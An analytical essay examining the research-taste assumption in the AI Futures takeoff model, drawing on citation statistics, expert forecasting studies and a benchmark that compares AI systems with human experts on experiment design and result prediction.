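Here z is how many standard deviations the AI is above the median researcher, E is effective compute, and a and b are constants that the forecasters choose. Each doubling of effective compute adds b to z, which multiplies taste by 1.53^b. This growth doesn't slow as the AI passes the best human researchers, although the full model includes a ceiling that eventually slows it.

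Writing about a variant of the model in *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) gives the slope as 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. At that rate, an AI would go from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile in just over a year. If overall AI progress were twice as fast, this would take about six months.

When the forecasters first chose this slope, nobody had measured AI taste in a way that could set it. They looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures and assumed taste would behave similarly. The starting point was also partly a judgement. With Kokotajlo's original settings, AI systems reached the taste of the median researcher at about the time they made coding ten times faster. Kokotajlo checked this and thought it sounded about right.

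### What an AI adds to a company's taste

In the AI Futures Model, an AI replaces every researcher whose taste is below its own. The company's taste is then the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs that replaced the others. Without AI, the company's average taste is 1.09, above the median of 1, because a few very good researchers raise the average. The next table shows what happens as the AI improves, assuming a best-to-median ratio of 3.7.

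| Position of the AI | Taste of the AI | Average taste of the company | Gain over a company without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 | 4% |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 90th percentile | 1.72 | 1.76 | 61% |
| 99th percentile | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.5 times |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.4 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 51 | 51 | 46 times |

An AI as good as the median researcher adds only 12%, because it improves only on the weaker half of the staff. Most of the gain within the human range comes between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile. Someone tracking only the company's progress might therefore see little effect from AI taste until the AI was already better than nearly everyone there.

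A critic who had discussed the model with the forecasters objected to averaging researchers' taste, arguing that the best few set directions for others and so should count for more than their own share. The objection is strong. If the three best researchers at a company of 1,000, each with a taste of 3.7, resigned, the company's average taste would fall by only 0.7% in the model. Companies pay tens of millions of dollars to keep such researchers, which they wouldn't do if losing them mattered so little.

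The forecasters replied that they had meant to use something other than an average but hadn't done so in time. They thought a faithful version would be complicated, because it would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. They added that the model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

A rough correction would make the gain in the final stretch smaller. Suppose the top 1% of researchers, whose average taste is about 3.1, choose half of the company's experiments, and everyone else chooses the other half. The company's taste is then about 2.1 without AI. An AI that matches the best researcher would raise it to 3.7, multiplying it by about 1.8 instead of 3.4.

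That is close to the assumption in AI 2027 that a real company already gets half the benefit of its best people on a log scale. For a ratio of 3.7, this rule gives a gain of √3.7, or about 1.9. So the newer, more detailed model gives a superhuman AI researcher nearly twice the gain in taste that the older rule would. Above the human range, the correction makes no further difference, because the AI chooses everything in either case.

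### Taste times throughput

The company's taste then enters the model's central formula:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput, X, is how much experimental work the company gets done. It depends on experiment compute, C, and on coding labour, L, from people and AI systems together:

X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The powers of 0.65 and 0.5 account for experiments and coders being less useful when many of them work in parallel. The bracket has the same form as Forethought's formula, with a central estimate of −0.155 for ρ. Taste is outside the bracket, so scarce compute doesn't limit it the way it limits labour.

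If coding labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, increasing coding labour alone tenfold multiplies research effort by 1.7, and increasing compute alone tenfold doubles it. Improving taste alone tenfold multiplies research effort by ten. The forecasters chose a formula in which only taste has no diminishing returns, and they have no measurement to support that choice.

The forecasters are also very unsure about throughput. Their 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. The critic of the average pointed out that the estimates behind X all concern human researchers, and that AI systems might learn to run experiments with less compute or to coordinate much better. The forecasters agreed that AI labour should ideally have its own penalties for working in parallel.

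### Does the bell curve fit real researchers?

The critic also had "no idea" whether somebody nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters answered that the model's ceiling on taste makes growth slower than exponential, but that an exponential is still a good approximation around the human range. Their evidence for that range was answers from twelve people, which they said to take with "a huge grain of salt".

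The forecasters used those answers to test whether taste is lognormal. If it is, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. They calculated the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher, and divided it by the gain per standard deviation between the median and the best. A ratio well above 1 would mean that taste rises faster near the top than a lognormal curve allows, and a ratio well below 1 would mean that it levels off.

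For example, suppose somebody judges the best of a thousand researchers to be 4 times as good as the median and 2.2 times as good as one at the 90th percentile. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by 1.57 between the median and the best, and by 1.55 between the 90th percentile and the best. Dividing the second factor by the first gives a ratio of 0.99. If the person had said 3 instead of 2.2, the ratio would be 1.17, which means a much steeper rise at the top.

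The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. But the same answers should give a higher ratio for 100 researchers than for 1,000, because the best researcher in a smaller population is closer to the 90th percentile. The forecasters may have inverted one of the fractions or calculated it in some other way.

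Either way, the survey only measures what twelve people believe. Their answers give no sign that they think taste levels off or rises sharply near the top of their field. Another commenter suspected that it rises sharply, because the best researcher finds ideas that nobody else could have picked first. This commenter suggested asking how much better the best researcher is than the tenth best, which would test this more directly than comparing the best with the median.

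A deeper problem with these percentiles is that nobody had measured research taste in people. A company can rank its staff by pay or reputation, but both depend on engineering, management and luck as well as taste. The critic thought somebody "really needs to do experiments" on taste and that such experiments had become possible, and the forecasters welcomed the idea.

### One number for several skills

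ronbodkin splits taste into two parts that improve at different rates. One, which the article calls transfer, is choosing changes whose benefit in small experiments survives in large ones. The other, validity, is choosing changes that improve something people want and not merely the score. A company can train an AI on transfer, since a larger experiment soon reveals whether the small one was right. Validity is harder to train, because it may take real use of the model to show that a better score was worthless.

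ronbodkin's main scenario assumes that transfer improves by the usual 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and validity by only half a standard deviation. On the original scale, each such year multiplies transfer by 3.6 and validity by 1.24. An AI that began level with the median researcher would match the best in transfer after about one year and in validity after about six. This one change moves the variant's date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

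Others doubt that taste rises with effective compute in the way the model describes. One commenter argued that a researcher's taste comes from experience with experiments and loses value as research moves into new areas. On this view, taste depends on how many experiments a researcher has seen recently and how well old lessons carry over. A second commenter argued that coding agents let human researchers run many more experiments, so their taste should improve faster too. The model keeps the human scale fixed and assumes that an AI's taste depends only on effective compute.

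### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project did not change the taste scale in its April 2026 update, which was mainly about coding. The project mentioned only minor changes to Kokotajlo's assumptions about what happens after coding is automated.

The scale changed in August with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update cites a forthcoming test of taste by P-Zero Research, whose early results suggested that AI taste was improving faster than the three forecasters had thought. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised both the slope and the ratio between the best and median researchers, and Halstead chose values for the first time. Kokotajlo already had the highest slope of the three, so changed nothing. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming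 the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile.

| Forecaster | Standard deviations per year at the 2025 pace | Best-to-median ratio | Yearly growth in AI taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 times |
| Lifland, from August | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 times |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 times |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 3.8 times |

Lifland's two changes compound. Over three years at the 2025 pace, AI taste would grow 14-fold with the old values and 22-fold with the new ones. A higher ratio also raises the milestones. A superintelligent AI researcher has 51 times the taste of the median researcher at the original ratio of 3.7, 64 times at 4, and 82 times at 4.35.

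The new evidence is better than a poll, but placing a model on the human scale still requires assumptions. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts. If those attempts came from median company researchers, and if a saving in compute counts as an equal gain in taste, the model is 2 standard deviations above the median on the original scale, at about the 98th percentile. If they came from researchers at the 90th percentile, the model is beyond the 99.9th. Equating compute savings with gains in taste is also doubtful, because in the forecasters' own formula ten times as much compute is worth much less than ten times the taste.

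By November the forecasters had concluded that the model's forecasts were too conservative. They read an outside assessment of Anthropic as implying that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In the median simulation of those that remained, AI systems had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The forecasters also looked for changes to the model's parameters and structure that might explain the error, but reached no firm conclusion.

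In the model, an AI whose taste matches the median researcher's raises a company's average taste by only about 12%, so nearly all of a 1.7-fold speedup would have to come from something else, such as faster coding. If AI systems were already helping researchers choose much better experiments, the model would not capture that effect, because it includes AIs replacing weaker researchers but not advising stronger ones.

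## How much do human researchers really differ in judgement?

The figures of 3.25 and 3.7 for the gap between the best and the median researcher are based on the beliefs of a handful of people. Much better data exist on how much scientists' publication records differ. Scholars have counted scientists' papers and citations for a century and found gaps far larger than threefold, but these counts depend on almost everything else that affects a career as well as on judgement. A few studies come closer to measuring judgement by asking experts to predict the results of experiments. It is hard to show from these studies that the best experts are much better than the rest.

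### Counting papers

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a historical table that ended in 1900. In both lists, the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and 11 with three.

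If the rule held exactly, 61% of authors would publish a single paper, 6% would publish ten or more, and one in a thousand would publish about 600 or more. That 600-fold gap in output between the top author in a thousand and the median one wouldn't imply a 600-fold difference in judgement. Many of the authors with one paper presumably did research only briefly. A curve like this can also arise among equally able people through what sociologists call cumulative advantage, where each paper makes the next one easier by bringing its author a job, money or students.

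William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, looked at people who all did research for a living. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) reports that some people at large American laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that publication rates were roughly lognormal. Shockley's explanation was that a scientist needs eight abilities to produce a paper:

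1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes that a journal asks for

If research output is the product of eight factors, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each one produces 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much.

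The first, third and fourth abilities belong to research taste. Being 50% better at those three multiplies output by about 3.4, and being 50% better at the other five multiplies it by 7.6. The 3.4 is close to the forecasters' figures, but only by coincidence, because Shockley chose 50% to illustrate the argument and didn't measure the eight abilities separately. The example still shows how a modest gap in judgement can produce a large gap in output.

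It also shows that the question the forecasters asked their friends is ambiguous, because the most productive person in a laboratory usually isn't the one with the best judgement. Suppose the eight abilities vary independently and by equal amounts, and the most productive person has 25.6 times the median output. That person will typically be about 3.4 times as good as the median at the three abilities that make up taste. Whoever is best at those three will be about 7 times as good as the median (25.6 to the power √(3/8)), but probably fairly ordinary at the other five. Somebody picturing "the best person" at a company could be thinking of either one.

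### Separating skill from luck

Citations allow a better analysis, because when a scientist has published many papers, we can better judge whether the good ones were flukes. The best-known attempt is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues. It covered 2,887 physicists along with scientists from other fields, according to EASE's summary for science editors, *Evolution of impact and productivity* (2017). It measured each paper by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

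Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is a fixed factor for each scientist and p is a random potential for each paper. Their first model assumed no differences in ability, so all papers drew their citations from the same distribution and scientists differed only in how many papers they published. That model didn't fit the data, because the most successful papers came from people whose other papers also did well. In the Q model, each scientist's Q stayed stable over their career.

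The team estimated how widely each quantity varies on a log scale. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those estimates.

| Quantity | Variance of the logarithm | Effect of one standard deviation | 99.9th percentile relative to the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable factor Q | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 4.1 |
| Number of papers in a career | 0.33 | 1.8 times | 5.9 |
| Q and number of papers together | 0.72 | 2.3 times | 14 |
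| Luck in a single paper | 0.93 | 2.6 times | 20 |

The third row is larger than the sum of the first two because scientists with a high Q also tend to publish slightly more.

The figures in the first row, 1.6 and 4.1, are close to the 1.53 and 3.7 in the forecasters' model, but they measure more than taste. Q covers whatever stays the same about a scientist from one paper to the next, including a well-equipped laboratory, good collaborators, clear writing, a field in which people cite one another a lot, and a famous name that makes readers look at the next paper. It also includes taste, because the Q model assumes that everybody draws projects from the same distribution. A scientist who consistently chose projects twice as promising would therefore have twice the Q.

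Luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in any single paper, far more than Q does. A paper by the median scientist would get more citations than a paper by the best scientist in a thousand about 15% of the time. By the same estimates, differences in Q would explain as much of the variation between scientists as luck does only after averaging over four or five papers. This is a problem for judging AI researchers by reputation, since a reputation may come from one or two famous successes. Some of this "luck" may be judgement that varies from one occasion to the next in the same scientist, but that isn't a stable difference between people.

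The same data also cast some doubt on the idea that taste improves with experience. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Average citations did rise over successful careers, but Sinatra and colleagues could explain the rise entirely by the growing number of papers. If judgement improved a lot over twenty years, we would expect later papers to do better, though perhaps it does improve and something else gets worse.

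Q could also miss some taste. A researcher who wastes fewer experiments can finish more papers, which would raise their paper count but not their Q. Citations are also a crude measure of value, since a discovery with ten times the citations could be worth a hundred times as much.

### Hiring from the top

A leading AI company hires selectively, so the gap in taste between its best and median researchers should be smaller than in the field as a whole. Suppose taste across the field follows the curve in the AI Futures Model, and a company hires 1,000 people who are all in the top tenth. Its median researcher is then at the field's 95th percentile and its best at the 99.99th. The best is 2.4 times as good as the median, compared with 3.7 times in a random sample of the same size.

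If the friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland were right about a gap of 3.25 inside their companies, and those companies hired this selectively, taste would have to vary more across the field than the model assumes. Each standard deviation would multiply taste by about 1.77, and the company's best researcher would have about 8 times the taste of the field's median researcher.

Real companies, though, have to judge taste indirectly, from papers, references, interviews and code. If those signals correlate with taste at 0.5, hiring the top tenth of candidates on them narrows the spread of taste by only about 11%, and the gap between best and median falls from 3.7 to 3.2. So hiring narrows the range a lot only if companies are good at recognising taste, and the luck in individual papers suggests that is hard. The scientists in the citation study had also already been selected to some extent, since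 the main analysis covered people who had published for at least twenty years.

### Do eminent researchers predict experiments better?

If taste differs widely and helps researchers advance, eminent researchers should be better at predicting experimental results. DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested this in economics in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to alternately press two keys for ten minutes, and varied one paragraph of the instructions. Some workers earned a few cents per hundred points, others earned money for charity, and others learned how well earlier participants had done. The researchers gave 208 academic experts the results of three of the 18 versions and asked them to forecast the average score in the other 15.

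More eminent experts were not more accurate. Full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and when the experts were split into three groups by citations, the least-cited group was the most accurate. Having written a paper on the topic of a particular version made no detectable difference to accuracy on that version, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error. When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether people ranked the 15 versions in the right order, undergraduates and online workers did about as well as the experts.

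Individuals did differ somewhat. An expert whose forecast for one version was 100 points closer than another's tended to be about 10 points closer on the other versions, compared with an average error of 169. Among online workers, the figure was 31 points. The researchers also fitted a statistical model with a careful and a careless type of forecaster, and estimated that 89% of the experts were careful. They then tried to pick out the best fifth of each group from its members' answers and characteristics. The students they chose beat the average expert, but the chosen experts were no better than experts in general. Selective hiring in academia may explain this, by keeping out most of the bad forecasters and so leaving few differences to find.

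Pooling opinions helped much more than choosing the right expert. The average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 points, which was better than 96% of the individual experts, and the average of five forecasts missed by 114. For ranking the versions, the average expert's correlation with the truth was about 0.4, while the pooled forecast's was 0.83. In the earlier illustration, where a team picks the best-looking of 100 experiments, a pooled judgement with that correlation yields almost three times the typical gain of one expert's judgement. The illustration is rough, but it suggests that a company could get an improvement of the size the forecasters describe without any exceptional researchers.

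DellaVigna and Pope also asked the experts which groups would forecast best, and the experts wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Respondents to the forecasters' survey probably knew more about their colleagues than these economists did, but they could easily have made the same mistake of overrating successful people's judgement.

This was one artificial task, and most people spent about twenty minutes on it. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) is much broader, with 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference, and confident forecasters were less accurate. Accuracy carried over from one study to another, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters". So the ability seems real, even though you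 can't tell who has it from their title or field.

Some evidence points the other way. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, describes a tournament in which social scientists predicted trends in society, such as political polarization. Those who had published on the topic tended to be more accurate. But familiarity with past data may help more in predicting trends than in predicting the results of experiments.

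### Predictions about AI experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* has the test closest to AI research itself. The study asked 25 language-processing researchers to compare pairs of ideas from published papers and say which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers had 2 to 90 papers each and spent about nine minutes on a pair. Five of them judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

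The study also took the best of the five people on each of five topics, and together these top scorers were right 60% of the time. This isn't evidence that the best researchers have better judgement than the typical researcher, because each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will score about 69% on average. The real figure was lower, probably because the researchers often gave the same answers.

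If the threefold gap were real and the median researcher were right on 60% of random pairs, such a test would show the best researcher being right on about 79%. In the illustration with 100 candidate experiments, a judge whose estimates have a correlation of r with the truth typically gains a factor of e to the power 2.5r. To gain 3.25 times as much as the median researcher, the best one needs an r that is higher by about 0.47. Being right on 60% of pairs corresponds to an r of 0.31, so the best researcher would need an r of about 0.78.

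This study could not have detected a difference between 60% and 79%, because luck alone typically moves a score on nine pairs by about 16 percentage points. With 200 pairs per person, luck would move a score by only about 3 points, so a difference that large could be found. The longer test would still not measure how well people come up with ideas, and a researcher with better ideas needs less skill at choosing among them.

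### Experts on the same task

Having several people do the same research with the same compute would come closer to measuring differences in judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with 24 experts to compare them with AI systems. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same limits on compute and time and the same coding agent to run the experiments. Their appendix reports "a large variance in human performance" but gives no individual scores and no number for the spread. One chart shows the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile of human attempts, pooled across all tasks.

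Even the individual scores would be weak evidence about the gap between the best and median researchers. There were 24 attempts, about three per task and apparently one per expert. With one attempt each, skill can't be distinguished from luck. If taste varies as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three people would typically be about 1.4 times as good as the middle one and about twice as good as the worst. A bit of luck in a single run could hide or double such a gap.

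The experts also differed in ways that have little to do with taste. They spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. They had to learn how to describe an experiment in enough detail for the coding agent to run it. A monitor rejected several proposals in a typical attempt, three-quarters of them for leaving out necessary details. Rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first ten hours of compute and the last ten. Rejected proposals used no compute, but some experts may have got used to the system faster than others.

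The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. The best AI system in this test was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best experts, but its final scores were only 14% higher. Similarly, a researcher who needs a third as much compute as another to reach a given score may end up with only a slightly better result if both have time to finish. The forecasters depend on gaps in compute efficiency leading to faster progress, which happens only if the better researcher can use the saved compute to keep improving.

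The simplest way to learn more would be to have the same experts each attempt several tasks. An attempt cost about $9,100 on average, mostly for the expert's time, so having 24 experts attempt all eight tasks would cost about $1.75 million, a small fraction of what one top AI researcher can earn in a year.

### What very high pay shows

Kokotajlo and Lifland also relied on salaries, which for superstars are hundreds of times a postdoc's. They argued that if companies pay people what they are worth, the best researchers must be enormously better than ordinary ones.

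A researcher's value to a company depends on how much compute they direct. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on experiment compute. A research leader who makes all of it 1% more productive than the next-best candidate would is worth an extra $50 million a year, which more than justifies a $30 million salary. A researcher who directs only $10 million of compute would have to make it twice as productive to add even $10 million. Small differences in skill can therefore lead to enormous differences in pay, and the largest salaries may reflect the size of research budgets more than differences in judgement.

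Companies also pay researchers for things other than judgement. A famous researcher may attract colleagues, reassure investors or know which methods worked at a rival company. That knowledge could save a lot of compute for a year, but the advantage fades as the methods spread, and it wouldn't make the researcher better at choosing the next experiment.

Pay can also understate differences between researchers. Shockley found that a research worker had to produce 30% to 50% more to get a 10% raise, even in laboratories where managers could count the papers. At that rate, someone who produced 25 times as much would earn only two to three times as much.

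A profession can evidently pay a lot for eminence that doesn't come with better forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope note that citations very strongly predict economists' salaries, but they found that citations don't predict how accurately researchers forecast experimental results. AI companies see the results of their researchers' choices sooner than universities do, and they have more money at stake, so the salaries they pay are probably a better guide to judgement. They are still weak evidence for any particular ratio.

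### Is a threefold gap plausible?

The best quantitative support comes from the citation data. If we treated all of Q as taste, the best of a thousand scientists would be 4.1 times as good as the median, or about 3.5 times inside a company that hires from the top tenth using the imperfect measures described above. If taste accounted for half the variance in log Q, the ratio inside the company would be about 2.4, and if it accounted for a quarter, about 1.9. A ratio of 3.25 would require taste to account for nearly nine-tenths of the variance, leaving very little for money, collaborators, writing and fame.

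A threefold gap is possible, but a gap of about twofold is easier to defend. The forecasts square this ratio to get the value of two steps, so lowering the ratio from 3.25 to 2.4 would cut that value by nearly half, and lowering it to 1.9 would cut the value by about two-thirds.

The estimate could be too low for AI research. Researchers at an AI company all depend on one scarce input, experiment compute, while the physicists in the sample didn't all share such a constraint, so good judgement might matter more in AI. And if taste also helps people finish more projects, part of its effect is in the 14-fold gap that includes the number of papers. These are reasonable arguments for a larger figure, but they aren't reasons to choose 3 over, say, 6.

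The forecasting studies justify lowering the estimate, but by less than they seem to. They show that eminence is a poor guide to who predicts experiments well, at least in social science, and that selected experts differ little on quick, unfamiliar questions. Nobody has yet measured how much researchers differ after months on a problem they chose themselves, which is the kind of work people had in mind when they answered the forecasters' surveys.

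## Do AI systems now design and interpret experiments better than experts?

The best AI systems probably design and interpret experiments better than experts on small problems with a clear score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half as much experiment compute. The evidence is more mixed in tests of how well AI systems predict results and in records of real research sessions at Anthropic.

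### A research test without coding

TasteVal has eight tasks on topics such as choosing training data, training language models from scratch, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them private, so no AI system can find a solution online. They chose problems where the best possible score is far beyond what an expert can reach, so the tasks can measure systems that are much better than people.

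The researcher, human or AI, describes experiments in words, and a coding agent runs them. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it reports the numbers without interpreting them. It isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. If an important detail is missing, it marks the experiment as failed and leaves the researcher to supply it.

Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI models, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. Only time when the chip is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so thinking uses almost none of them, but every training run uses some. After each experiment, the researcher sees a score on one set of data. The final result depends on a second set that the researcher never sees.

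This division of labour might have handicapped the models, since they can't inspect the code or run anything themselves. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It did about three times as many training runs at half the cost, but was no more efficient with compute than when it worked through the coding agent.

The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task was the best expert attempt, while a model's score was the average of its six attempts. To beat the baseline, a model therefore has to do better on average than the best of about three experts.

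Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead helped to design the test, which may be why its main measure fits their forecasting model so well.

### Working out a compute multiplier

That measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute an AI needs to reach it. On each task, a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1.

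Suppose a model passes the expert's final score of 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5 after 40. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the two attempts at the lower of their final scores, which is 1. The expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The model's progress after hour 20 doesn't affect the multiplier. If a weaker model ends at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.6 after four hours, the weaker model's multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

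The overall figure is a geometric mean over attempts and tasks. A model that is four times as efficient as the experts on one task and a quarter as efficient on another scores 1.

This comparison doesn't work for models far from the human level. Every model that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, and the multiplier doesn't reflect how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result into human units using models they could measure against two references. The 2.3 for Opus 5.5 therefore comes from a comparison with Opus 5.0. The conversion adds some uncertainty, because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

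### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows nine of them.

| AI system | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (experts = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
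| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

The experts would have needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours. Of the nine models, only Opus 5.5 has a multiplier whose interval is entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier hardly changes when everyone is scored on only the other seven.

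The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude. They should be even wider, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' attempts but treated the experts' attempts as fixed. The intervals therefore don't account for the possibility that the experts were unlucky on several tasks, so parity between Opus 5.5 and the best experts is somewhat more plausible than the interval suggests. A typical expert would presumably do worse than the best of three.

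The cost difference is much clearer. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and all the supporting agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). At that rate, the yearly gain would be 16-fold, with the interval running from about 5-fold to more than 100-fold.

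Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any one model's multiplier, because an unusual choice of tasks shifts all the models' multipliers together. When they varied the method, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts, the median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence for a break in the trend was weakest when they left out the two newest models, but the break still appeared in 82% of their resampled datasets.

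Final scores have improved much more slowly. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

### Why the two measures diverge

The gap probably comes from diminishing returns within each attempt. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, because the easy improvements come first. A model that is twice as efficient reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. If the next doubling of compute adds another 0.1, the model ends at 1.1. It has a compute multiplier of 2, but its final score is only 10% higher than the expert's. Opus 5.5 fits this pattern, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 and a final score 14% higher.

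Returns to compute seem to diminish faster at higher scores. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. Some of the acceleration in the compute multiplier since December 2025 may therefore reflect models reaching a level where a slightly better result is worth a lot of compute. At that level, the multiplier would accelerate even if final scores improved steadily.

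Saving half the compute is valuable to a company that needs one improvement before it can start on the next. If a company wants the best possible result on a fixed problem by a fixed date, the final score is the better guide, and by that measure the advantage over experts is small.

### How the models went about it

In each of the best expert attempts, the expert proposed about 49 experiments and cancelled about five partway through. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled one or two. The counts aren't fully comparable, because models such as Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment.

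Newer models also make better use of the last part of their time budget. After 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings.

Interpreting results remains a weakness. In transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 took less care than the strongest experts to rule out luck. The transcripts don't show how much compute this wastes. But if Fable 5.1 roughly matches the experts despite this weakness, it is probably better than they are at something else, such as finding relevant methods or choosing what to try first.

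Opus 5.0 did considerably better with more thinking, as its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Making it keep thinking while experiments ran cost 53% more and seemed to raise its efficiency by another 38%, although the interval ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. A company short of chips for experiments could use more AI reasoning to run them on fewer chips, as long as it has chips for the reasoning.

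### Predicting results in advance

In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. They gave each model the task, a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, and asked it to predict that experiment's score.

Each prediction's error is the amount it missed by, divided by how much scores in that attempt had typically changed from one experiment to the next. If scores had typically changed by 0.02, a prediction that missed by 0.01 had an error of 0.5. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it would equal the best so far gave 0.56.

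Even a perfect predictor would make errors, because results vary randomly between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this minimum error at 0.21 or higher. The best models had an error of roughly 0.41, about halfway between the minimum and the error from predicting that each score will equal the last one. Errors have been falling by only about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap around October 2030. The models' much faster gains in compute efficiency probably came mostly from other skills.

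*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested predictions for 288 ideas that AI models had proposed for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. The best predictor, again Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance in results and was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. It underestimated large effects, predicting about 1.2 times the typical effect when the actual effect was twice the typical size.

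Explaining 49% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.7 between predictions and results. In the earlier illustration, where a team picks the best-looking of 100 experiments, a judge with that correlation would typically get 5.8 times the median gain, about half the gain from perfect judgement. That is probably optimistic for real research. For half of the ideas, the models were told to propose something plausible that would make the score worse. Real candidates are all ideas that somebody hopes will work, so the good ones are harder to pick out. Accuracy also varied a lot between problems. Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variance on one task about toxic comments, but only 39% on dog breeds, where it predicted that one change would hurt badly and the change helped.

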